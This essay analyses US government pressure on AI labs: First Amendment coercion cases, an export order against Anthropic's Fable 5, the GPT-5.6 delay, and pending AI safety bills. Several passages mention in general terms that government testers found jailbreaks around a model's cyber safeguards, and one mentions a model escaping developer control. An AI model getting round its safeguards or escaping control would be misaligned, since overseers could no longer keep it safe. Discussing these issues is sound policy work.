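Direct pressure from the White House seems unlikely. Trump had rejected limits on the technology, and Amodei was already one of the most outspoken supporters of a slowdown before the September lunch. At the White House, while other executives praised the industry's progress, Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were "still under discussion". The decision probably owes a lot to Amodei's own beliefs, since it matches what he had argued for months.

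Officials may have influenced Anthropic indirectly. In October the Super Intelligence Force had warned all AI companies after Anthropic's incidents on government systems. Anthropic had also promised, under the September accord, to put controls on its models during training. Three days after Amodei's announcement, the company accepted the task force's January 31 deadline for minimum internal standards, and it may have known roughly what to expect before the announcement. New controls are usually easier to add before a large training run than halfway through, so the accord could have affected the timing even if nobody in government mentioned a delay.

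Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. Its prospectus warned investors that errors or security failures by autonomous models could cause real-world harm, and another embarrassing incident could hurt the company's reputation with customers and shareholders. But six weeks is a long time to hold back when competitors are releasing models quickly. Accepting that disadvantage is better evidence of conviction than a promise that required no sacrifice, unless Anthropic was short of computing power or had other reasons to start late.

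Anthropic might also benefit if its example led competitors to slow down or the government to impose the same limits on everyone. In that case, the company would be trying to influence officials, not the other way around. Amodei's title and public campaign for a slower pace make this plausible, but the company could still be sincerely concerned about safety.

What Anthropic does in January may provide better evidence. If it finishes specific security work before it starts training, or waits longer because that work is incomplete, its own explanation will look stronger. If it starts exactly when new computing capacity becomes available and can show little improvement in its safeguards, a commercial explanation will look more likely. Outsiders would need records of what the task force and Anthropic told each other in October and November to determine whether officials influenced Anthropic.

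## When does pressure on a lab break the law?

American officials may try to persuade a company to do almost anything, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it into suppressing protected speech. Whether a phone call about an AI model breaks this rule depends on whether the official made a threat and was trying to suppress speech. A binding order, such as the one against Fable 5, also raises the question of whether Congress authorized the department to issue it.

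### Three Supreme Court cases

The rule against coercion comes from a dispute over paperbacks. In 1956 Rhode Island created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission had no power to ban books or prosecute sellers, but it sent wholesalers lists of "objectionable" titles, including the bestseller *Peyton Place*, and told them that cooperating would remove the need to recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up with visits. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*.

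Bantam Books and three other publishers sued over official notices that had led a wholesaler to withdraw their books. Rhode Island's highest court found no violation because the wholesaler was free to ignore the notices. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threat of prosecution. An official can therefore break the law by pressuring a company, even without direct power to punish it. This matters for White House advisers, who cannot fine an AI lab or restrict its exports.

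The Supreme Court returned to the subject 61 years later in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. In February 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, Vullo offered to overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later wrote to insurers and banks about the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut ties with the NRA.

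All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, amounted to unconstitutional coercion. Their test is whether a reasonable person could understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of prosecution. Some of the NRA's insurance really was illegal, and Vullo could enforce insurance law against it, but not to punish the NRA's opinions.

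The NRA won on the legal principle but received no damages. In July 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from a claim for damages, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). American officials generally have this immunity unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

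*Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) concerns what people must prove before a court will consider whether officials coerced anyone. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that most of the plaintiffs could not link the removal of their posts to anything officials had told a platform. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Even the user with the best evidence could not show that officials were likely to cause more removals in future, which she had to do to get a court order against them.

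The case ended in a settlement in March 2026. It bars three federal health and cybersecurity agencies for ten years from threatening five social media platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful. The settlement does not cover AI labs and contains no finding that officials had coerced anyone. The Brownstone Institute, which opposed pandemic restrictions, dismissed the concessions as "decorative", but the law professor Eugene Volokh considered the agreement a victory of sorts, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

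**A later case that succeeded**

In April 2026 two people whose speech had disappeared from the internet met the *Murthy* standard. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Mark Hodges had created an app called Eyes Up for sharing videos of the agents' work. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app in October 2025, after officials contacted the companies. Excerpts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) show why Judge Jorge Alonso blamed the government:

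- Both companies had already reviewed the material and allowed it.
- They changed their minds immediately after hearing from officials.
- Attorney General Pamela Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem publicly took credit for the removals.

Alonso found that the officials had probably broken the law. Bondi had spoken of "demanding" that Apple remove an app, and both officials had talked about arrests or prosecutions in the same public statements. Volokh adds in a blog post that the government did not argue that the First Amendment did not protect this material. In November the government agreed to a permanent court order, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented Rosado and Hodges.

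### How serious must a threat be?

Before *Vullo*, lower courts disagreed about how much pressure was unlawful. According to Lakier's 2026 law review article, *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, some judges asked mainly whether an official had tried to use threats to suppress speech, while others also required a threat so serious that the company had no reasonable choice but to obey.

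In 1994, members of Congress pressed National Public Radio not to broadcast commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner convicted of killing a police officer, and the broadcaster dropped them. A federal court rejected Abu-Jamal's claim because the broadcaster could have refused. But in 2015 another court ruled against Tom Dart, an Illinois sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried sex-related advertisements. It did so even though Dart had no power to prosecute the companies for the federal crimes he hinted at, and the companies denied that he had coerced them.

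Lakier argues that *Vullo* settles the disagreement in favour of the first approach. She thinks the First Amendment prohibits "constitutional evasion", in which officials use informal power to do what the Constitution stops them from doing formally. On this reading, an official who makes even a minor threat or offers a small favour breaks the law, whether or not the company gives in. Lakier supports this strict rule because informal pressure is hard to detect and a company with little to gain from defending someone else's speech may give in to a weak threat.

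Vullo warned that a broad rule would make regulators afraid to say anything critical. Lakier replies that officials can criticise a company as harshly as they like, as long as they do not attach a penalty. They can also protect themselves by explaining their reasons and making clear that the company is free to refuse. The FBI adopted guidelines along these lines for its contacts with social media companies.

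The Court's wording mostly supports Lakier, since its test depends on how a reasonable person would understand the official and does not require an irresistible threat. But Vullo was a powerful regulator who had allegedly offered a specific bargain, so the justices did not have to decide how to treat a vague hint from an adviser with no powers. They also did not expressly reject the lower courts' narrower decisions. Lakier accepts that some judges may therefore keep applying the old approach.

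Volokh was one of the lawyers on the NRA's side in *Vullo*. Like Lakier, he favours protecting speakers from official pressure on the companies they depend on. His most important contribution on AI instead addresses whether a chatbot's answers are speech at all.

### A telephone call and the four factors

Courts usually consider four factors when deciding whether an official coerced a company: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that they are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reported.

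Suppose a senior Commerce Department official calls the chief executive of an AI lab. The official says government testers have found a way around the safeguards on the lab's new model, sends the results, and asks the lab to delay the release for three weeks. For now, assume that releasing the model counts as protected speech.

| Factor | What happened | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | The official asked politely and gave reasons | Persuasion |
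| Power over the company | The department can restrict exports of the model | Coercion |
| The company's reaction | The chief executive told colleagues that they could refuse but that the results were worrying | Persuasion |
| Consequences | The official mentioned none | Persuasion |

This call is probably lawful. The department's power makes the request harder to ignore, but powerful officials may still make requests. In the Missouri case, an appeals court came close to saying otherwise when it held that even polite requests from the FBI could be coercive because of the bureau's authority. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

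Suppose the official adds, "You saw what happened to Anthropic." The official hasn't named a penalty, but a chief executive would take the remark to mean an export order. Judge Alonso treated similar hints as evidence of coercion, so the remark would probably make the pressure unlawful.

If the official instead offers to speed up the lab's licence to send chips to a data centre abroad, the offer is much like a threat under *Vullo*, because the lab would reasonably assume that refusing could slow the licence down. An offer to finish the safety tests sooner if the lab provides more computing power is different, because the benefit is part of the request itself and the offer is just a way of getting the tests done.

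Who makes the call may matter less than one would expect. If a White House science adviser makes the original polite request, the case for treating it as persuasion is stronger, because the adviser cannot restrict the model. But if the adviser threatens to ask the Commerce Department for an order, having no personal authority is a poor defence, since the Rhode Island commission could also only recommend prosecution and still lost.

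The lab's reaction is useful evidence but can mislead. A lab that refuses a request and releases its model on time may never have felt threatened, or it may have felt threatened and refused anyway. In the Backpage case, the court said that a threat can be illegal even if the company ignores it. A company might also obey a polite request because its chief executive is nervous, which would not make the request a threat.

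In one account of Howard Lutnick's June call to Sam Altman, Lutnick asked whether the government had finished testing GPT-5.6, and in the other he warned Altman not to release it without approval. The question is closer to persuasion, and the warning is closer to coercion. Both accounts came from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters, so a judge would need notes or testimony from the people on the call.

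The official's purpose can matter more than any of the four factors. An official might threaten an export order to prevent cyberattacks, or because the model gives unflattering answers about the president. The threat is the same, but in the second case the official is plainly trying to suppress opinions.

### Is an AI model speech?

Courts have given computer code some protection since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online, but the government treated this as an export that could require a licence. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case is a useful precedent for AI labs because it also concerned export controls on software.

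But code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and the government has more freedom to regulate those functions. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not any idea it expressed. Officials could defend a request to stop a model from producing working attack software in the same way.

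A lab has a weaker First Amendment claim for model weights than for source code, because people cannot read ideas in billions of numbers. Its claim would be stronger if it relied on the model's answers or on its own decisions about how the model should respond. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies make protected choices when they select and arrange other people's posts. A lab that trains a chatbot to discuss politics in a particular way also seems to make expressive choices, although it cannot predict each answer.

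In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should generally protect a chatbot's answers. The program has no rights, but its creators may have a right to speak through it, and its users have a right to receive information and to express themselves with it. The argument about users is more convincing because it applies even when nobody at the lab intended a particular answer.

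In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output was speech. The lawsuit was against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The ruling left the question open, so a lab that challenged government pressure in court could not safely assume that it would win.

For safety requests, the official's purpose and the breadth of the request probably matter most. An official who asks a lab to block instructions for attacking a power grid is mainly trying to prevent damage. The government could require some such safeguards through a properly written law, so the request does not necessarily evade a constitutional limit. Delaying the whole model is harder to justify because it also withholds millions of harmless answers. A lab could argue that officials should ask for a narrower safeguard instead.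 The government could reply that nobody knows which safeguard will work until the tests are finished, an argument that is more convincing for a delay of three weeks than for one of six months.

Calling a request a safety measure does not settle whether officials may threaten a company over it. An official who asks a company to stop its chatbot from spreading false medical advice may want to save lives, but is also asking the company to favour one side of a dispute. The attorneys general who complained about chatbots' sexual conversations with children also objected to what the chatbots said, but states have more freedom to protect children from such material than to control political debate.

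### Missouri's letter about Trump

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, made demands that had much less to do with safety. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Bailey called the answers "deeply misleading" and threatened them with a claim for deceptive business practices. He also demanded documents about whether the companies suppressed or down-ranked information to shape the answers.

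The four factors point much more clearly towards coercion in Bailey's case than in the invented call. Bailey accused the companies of misleading the public, had the power to enforce Missouri's consumer law, and told them they might have broken it. Little is known about how threatened the companies felt. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond.

Bailey's demand differs from a safety request mainly in its subject, because a ranking of presidents is a political opinion even when the person asking wants it to rest on facts. Consumer law can punish a company for lying about its product, so Bailey might have had a case if a company had promised that its chatbot never made mistakes. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce such laws does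 not entitle him to use them as a threat to change how a chatbot talks about Trump.

Bailey wanted the chatbots to give new answers as well as stop giving the old ones. Lakier argues that the rule against coercion should cover both kinds of demand, since the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. But the rule would be hard to enforce against demands for new answers. Someone whose post has disappeared can sue over the loss, while a user who gets a more flattering answer about a president may never know that anything has changed. The companies are the most likely to sue, but Douek thought they had political reasons to appease Bailey instead.

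Bailey had helped lead the *Murthy* lawsuit, in which Missouri and other states accused federal officials of pressuring social media companies. He was now pressuring AI companies in much the same way.

### Was the June directive legal?

The order that forced Fable 5 offline was formal, so its legality depends on whether the department had the power to issue it, not only on whether the department threatened anyone. Its authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports with both civilian and military uses.

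The department's best argument comes from the part of the act on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a company that it needs a licence. Officials had sent chip companies letters of this kind for years. They could also argue that a foreign spy may gain as much from using a powerful model over the internet as from receiving a copy. If the danger was immediate, waiting months for a public rule would defeat the purpose of the controls.

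Critics can reply that the same part of the act covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. No public notice had identified Fable 5, and the department's export-control chief acknowledged that he had not formally consulted other agencies. The government would have to argue that an interim control can come before the rest of the process. That reading suits an emergency, but it could also let officials skip the process whenever they liked.

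The department's case is also weak on what counts as an "export." A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 receives text, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export law can cover dangerous technical knowledge, so the department could argue for restricting answers that contain it. That argument wouldn't justify restricting other answers, and most of what customers received had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

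The June letter was also unusually broad because it covered all foreigners. Just Security notes that these letters normally require licences for dealings with specific parties that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The order was a sharp change for the department, which had announced in May 2025 that it would drop President Biden's rule on AI exports because it would have "stifled American innovation".

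The department probably could have used a letter to restrict access by specific foreign customers it had reason to suspect. The ban on all foreigners is much harder to defend, especially because it covered Anthropic's employees, whom the company already knew and could supervise.

**Why the letters are private**

Export law generally keeps licence information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects companies' trade secrets and customer lists, and it can keep suspected buyers from learning what the government knows about them. Companies can still talk about the letters they receive. In 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government had restricted sales of its advanced chips to China. Secrecy made less sense for the June directive, because Anthropic's customers noticed within hours that the models were gone.

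**What a court could do**

Even a good argument against the directive might fail in court, because Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger can still claim that officials acted completely outside their powers, but judges demand a very clear violation. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions that the department had imposed on a Chinese subsidiary of Esquel, a clothing company, over alleged forced labour. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

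Claims based on the Constitution have a better chance, because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to block them. Anthropic could have argued that the order restricted speech, as Junger did about encryption, or that it was retaliation for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security reported speculation about such a motive in June, but speculation would not prove it, and the judges in the Pentagon lawsuits disagreed about officials' motives even with far more documents in front of them.

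Anthropic could also have ignored the order and defended itself when the government tried to punish it. But it would have risked large fines, and possibly prison sentences for its managers, if its untested legal argument failed.

The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, which makes a ruling less likely because courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that no longer exist. The government would have an obvious defence on this ground against the customer who sued on June 23. A judge can still continue the case if the government is likely to repeat its conduct before anyone could get a ruling. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help the customer argue that a repeat is likely.

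### Why judges rarely get to decide

A company that officials press usually has the best evidence but the least desire to sue. In the cases Lakier examines, credit card companies left Backpage to sue the sheriff, and insurers left the NRA to sue Vullo. Both industries had to keep dealing with government after the dispute. AI labs are in the same position, since an official they sue may influence their next release.

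NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, is an exception. In February 2026 it sued the Federal Trade Commission, arguing that the commission had made burdensome demands for information and discouraged advertisers from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard is small and its whole business depends on those ratings, so it may have little to lose by suing. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now also leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on law enforcement, so AI labs have a reason to follow the case.

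The cost of obeying matters too. In 1962 President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of defence contracts to stop them from raising prices. They gave in but raised prices again within a year, because keeping prices low was expensive. By contrast, radio stations across the country lost almost nothing when they dropped 22 songs in 1971, after the Federal Communications Commission warned them about drug-related lyrics.

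A lab is more like the steel companies when officials ask for a long delay. When officials complain about a chatbot's answer, the lab is more like the radio stations, because it can change how the chatbot ranks presidents, for example, without losing many customers. Labs may therefore be least willing to fight the demands that are easiest to challenge under the First Amendment.

Outsiders who want to sue need to know what officials said. The NRA could describe some of Vullo's private dealings only because it had a confidential source. Most people have no such source, and a judge may dismiss their case before they can demand documents.

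A customer who lost access to GPT-5.6 in June would have had an unusual advantage in showing who caused the loss, because OpenAI publicly attributed the limited release to the government's request. But the customer would still have had to prove that the request contained a threat and that officials wanted to suppress speech. A court would also soon have had nothing left to stop, because OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the preview began.

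Labs can rarely recover damages for unlawful pressure. Congress lets people seek damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but it has created no similar right against federal officials in cases about speech. Even state officials may be immune, as Vullo was. Most lawsuits over federal pressure can therefore only ask a judge to prevent future violations, which is why the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had to show a risk of future harm.

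A change of government can also end a case. The Trump administration sympathised with the plaintiffs who had sued over Biden-era pressure on social media, and DiResta argues that the government "wanted to lose" by the time it settled the *Murthy* case. The Justice Department (2026) settled another such lawsuit, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May. Settlements like these leave other companies without a ruling on what officials may say.

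Even when plaintiffs clearly win, relief comes late. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), Eric Goldman called the Chicago case a "textbook example" of illegal pressure but noted that the government had already made the Facebook group and the app unavailable for months. Rosado and Hodges obtained their permanent court order 13 months after the removals.

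## Should informal pressure be disclosed, limited or replaced by law?

Companies seldom sue and courts act slowly, so people who want to change how officials press AI labs mostly look to the president and Congress. The Trump administration prefers to keep its requests informal. Free-speech groups and two senators would still allow such requests but require officials to disclose them. Other members of Congress want a regulator with the legal power to stop a dangerous model.

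### The case for staying informal

Speed is the main argument for informal requests. In June, White House officials got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 before the government had finished its testing framework. Legislation takes much longer. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator would have 180 days to write rules for labs' safety frameworks, and large labs would have a year to publish the frameworks. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the public release of GPT-5.6.

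A law can also cover the wrong models. The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. If labs learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it, while an official could call any company the same day.

Some supporters of legislation accept this problem. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supported the July bill, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to Capitol Releases. Freedman proposed that the government rely on independent testers who can update their methods, so that Congress would not have to write every test into law.

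Sam Altman of OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 talks "a very productive process", though OpenAI had good reason to praise officials who might soon review its next model. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, also thought the administration's efforts were right in the circumstances, but he told Axios that "we should never have been here", because Congress had spent years failing to pass technology laws.

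The argument that informal pressure works faster than law is convincing for a danger that nobody foresaw. It is weaker for emergencies that Congress can anticipate, because a law passed in advance can give officials an emergency power that takes effect at once.

### Two proposals for disclosure

The free-speech group FIRE has drafted a model law, the *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), that would make officials disclose their contacts with online platforms. The White House budget office would publish a record of each contact within 72 hours. The record would name the agency and the company, describe or reproduce the message, and give the official's reasons and legal authority. The president and vice president would be exempt.

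The last two items would help an AI lab most. An official who wanted a release delayed would have to explain why in writing, and could not easily imply that the law required the delay. But the model law covers only communications about content on a platform. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* treats chatbots as platforms, but an unreleased model has no published content, so the model law would probably not cover a request to delay its release.

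In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a broader bill. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) has these main terms:

- **A ban on coercion.** Federal officials may not threaten a broadcaster, online platform or AI company to make it change what people can say or see. Hinting at a penalty also counts.
- **Lawsuits.** People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, and state attorneys general can sue for their residents. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* points out that they can win even if the company ignored the threat.
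- **A log.** At least every 120 days, agencies send records of their contacts to the White House science office, which publishes summaries and identifies any requests.
- **Complaints.** A company can report an official through the same website. The science office then has 15 days to send the complaint to the agency's inspector general and to Congress.
- **Exceptions.** The ban does not apply to lawful investigations, warrants or instructions about the government's own use of an AI system.

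The last exception would probably cover much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude.

a16z's *Jawboning Little Tech* supports the bill, mainly for the sake of start-ups. It argues that large companies have friends in government and staff to handle its requests, while a small company may have to treat a suggestion as an order. The investment firm a16z, also known as Andreessen Horowitz, has stakes in AI companies, including OpenAI, and would benefit if officials put less pressure on them. Its argument about start-ups is plausible, but the main cases so far have involved some of the most valuable companies in the world.

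It is unclear whether the bill would cover a request to delay a model's release. The ban concerns changes to an AI system's output and limits on who can interact with it. A judge could decide that a delay limits who can interact with the system, or that Congress meant to ban only censorship. The log is broader because it includes contacts about a system's "potential expression" and the company's policies on it. A request for stricter safeguards would probably go in the log, but a request about a release date might not. Congress could remove the doubt by adding requests about a model's release, safeguards, tests or customers to the bill.

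The bill also gives the log to the White House science office, which is awkward because the office would be publishing summaries of its own requests. It was one of the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Inspectors general would audit agencies' reporting every two years, and senior members of two congressional committees would see the unredacted records. In its review of the bill, the Cato Institute would rather let the public read the original messages. The bill also lacks a clear punishment for officials who fail to report a contact, and Cato wants one.

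The president could introduce much of this without Congress. As a16z suggests, an executive order could specify which officials may contact companies and require them to report those contacts. The next president could cancel the order, but it could take effect within weeks.

### Security flaws and the risk of silence

A public log could help attackers. If an entry showed that testers had found a way around a model's cyber safeguards, attackers would know where to look, and 72 hours is rarely enough to fix such a flaw. Anthropic, for example, needed 18 days to bring back Fable 5 with a new safeguard. The danger is greatest when the model is already on sale. The 120-day reporting cycle in the JAWBONE Act would usually allow more time, though an agency could report a contact made just before the cycle ended.

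Officials can disclose a request without disclosing the flaw that prompted it. Anthropic told the public about the Fable 5 dispute on the day of the order but described the jailbreak only in general terms. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August similarly asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

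The JAWBONE Act excludes properly classified information from the log altogether, so even members of Congress would not see it there. Many of the most important requests to AI labs concern cyberattacks, and officials could classify most of what they say on that subject. A better rule would require the government to publish the date, company and type of every request, and to send the rest to the congressional intelligence committees.

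Officials might also stop raising concerns if they feared a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline. The Cato Institute warns that an overly strict law could discourage agencies from giving companies useful information in a crisis. The bill reduces this risk by making the government pay any damages awarded against an official, unless the official acted in a "willful and wanton" way. In that case, the official would have to pay the damages personally and repay the government's cost of defending the case. Judges would also consider whether the official had made clear that the message had no legal force, which gives officials an easy way to protect themselves.

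Requiring a log of every message between officials and AI labs would be a mistake. Government testers and a lab's engineers may exchange hundreds of technical questions about one model, and testers who had to report each one might ask fewer. The log should cover only requests to change or delay something.

Disclosure would not stop every improper call. The bill covers spoken messages, but agencies would have to rely partly on employees to report their own calls. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) says officials could still use coercion in private, but supports the bill because it would make this clearly illegal. FIRE argues that transparency is not enough and that officials should also face consequences.

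### Four proposals for binding rules

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues for AI legislation on the grounds that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. A law would also let labs know the standard in advance and would apply it to companies without allies in the White House.

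By early December 2026 Congress had three main bills to consider, and Anthropic had privately circulated a fourth proposal. The FRONTIER Act terms below come from its July version. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, which would still let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what showing | How the lab could object |
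|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a temporary order | In federal court in Washington, which must act quickly |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | None at first, because the lab needs approval before release | Probably by asking a court to review a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; an emergency order requires "serious and immediate danger" | Its sponsors promise "due process" |
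| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Before the judge, then probably on appeal |

The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only listed types of incident count, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, temporary orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Deliberately disobeying an emergency order could lead to ten years in prison.

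The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If the government did nothing, a lab could release its model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a lab's models gain abilities. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises that Americans' safety will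 never depend "on a company's promise". But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

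**Anthropic's draft.** Politico published Anthropic's confidential proposal on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. The proposal uses the same figures as the July FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion, but the danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

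The department would then have to persuade a judge, who would decide "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

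Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the judge would have to consider the harm a block might do to the lab, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This seems slightly overstated, because the government would already have to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The stronger criticism is that a judge would have to settle a difficult technical question very quickly, and a mistake could not be undone.

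Anthropic's proposal would regulate Anthropic itself, and the company had lost two products to a government order four months before the leak, so it had an obvious interest in making such orders harder to issue. Its experience is also a fair argument for involving a judge, since the government never published the evidence behind the June order. Anthropic described the draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

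All four proposals leave the Commerce Department, which switched off Fable 5, in charge of starting a case or making the decision. The bills would give it clearer powers and make it justify its decisions, but they would not guarantee better judgement. They would also need many more testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan, warned that compulsory checks are only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million in other reports, and cited an estimate that it needs $84 million.

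The bills are unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed would have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump, who has opposed new AI legislation, can veto a bill.

### One two-week delay under three systems

Suppose government testers find a possible jailbreak on a Monday in a model that a lab plans to release that Thursday. They want two weeks to check whether it works.

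| | Informal request | Request with disclosure | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The lab, under whatever pressure it feels | The lab, with the official's reasons in writing | The commerce secretary, a regulator or a judge |
| How long does it take? | One call on Monday, but officials can keep extending the delay | A call on Monday and written reasons by Thursday; the request expires after 14 days | Hours or days for an order; no order is needed if the model has no licence yet |
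| What goes on record? | Perhaps someone's private notes | The request, the reasons and the legal authority, without technical details | A written finding, a licensing decision or a court filing |
| Who can object? | The lab, at its own risk | The lab at once, and customers and Congress after publication | The lab in court, and perhaps customers who can prove harm |

The middle column combines FIRE's 72-hour deadline with a time limit that neither disclosure proposal contains. The JAWBONE Act alone would be too slow to help during the delay. If the lab complained on Monday, the complaint might reach the inspector general a day after the two weeks ended, and the public might not read about the request for more than four months. Late disclosure would still help Congress judge the official's conduct.

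Under binding rules, the result would depend heavily on the bill. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the tests were finished. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the lab might have found the problem weeks earlier. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to make at least a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a suspected jailbreak might not be enough to support that finding. Anthropic's draft would be even harder for the government, because testers who were unsure would have to convince a judge by Thursday.

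OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly 13 days after its limited preview. Altman posted that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" until the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group. A log with written reasons could have shown what officials still wanted to test, whether they rejected any customers and what Howard Lutnick asked of Altman.

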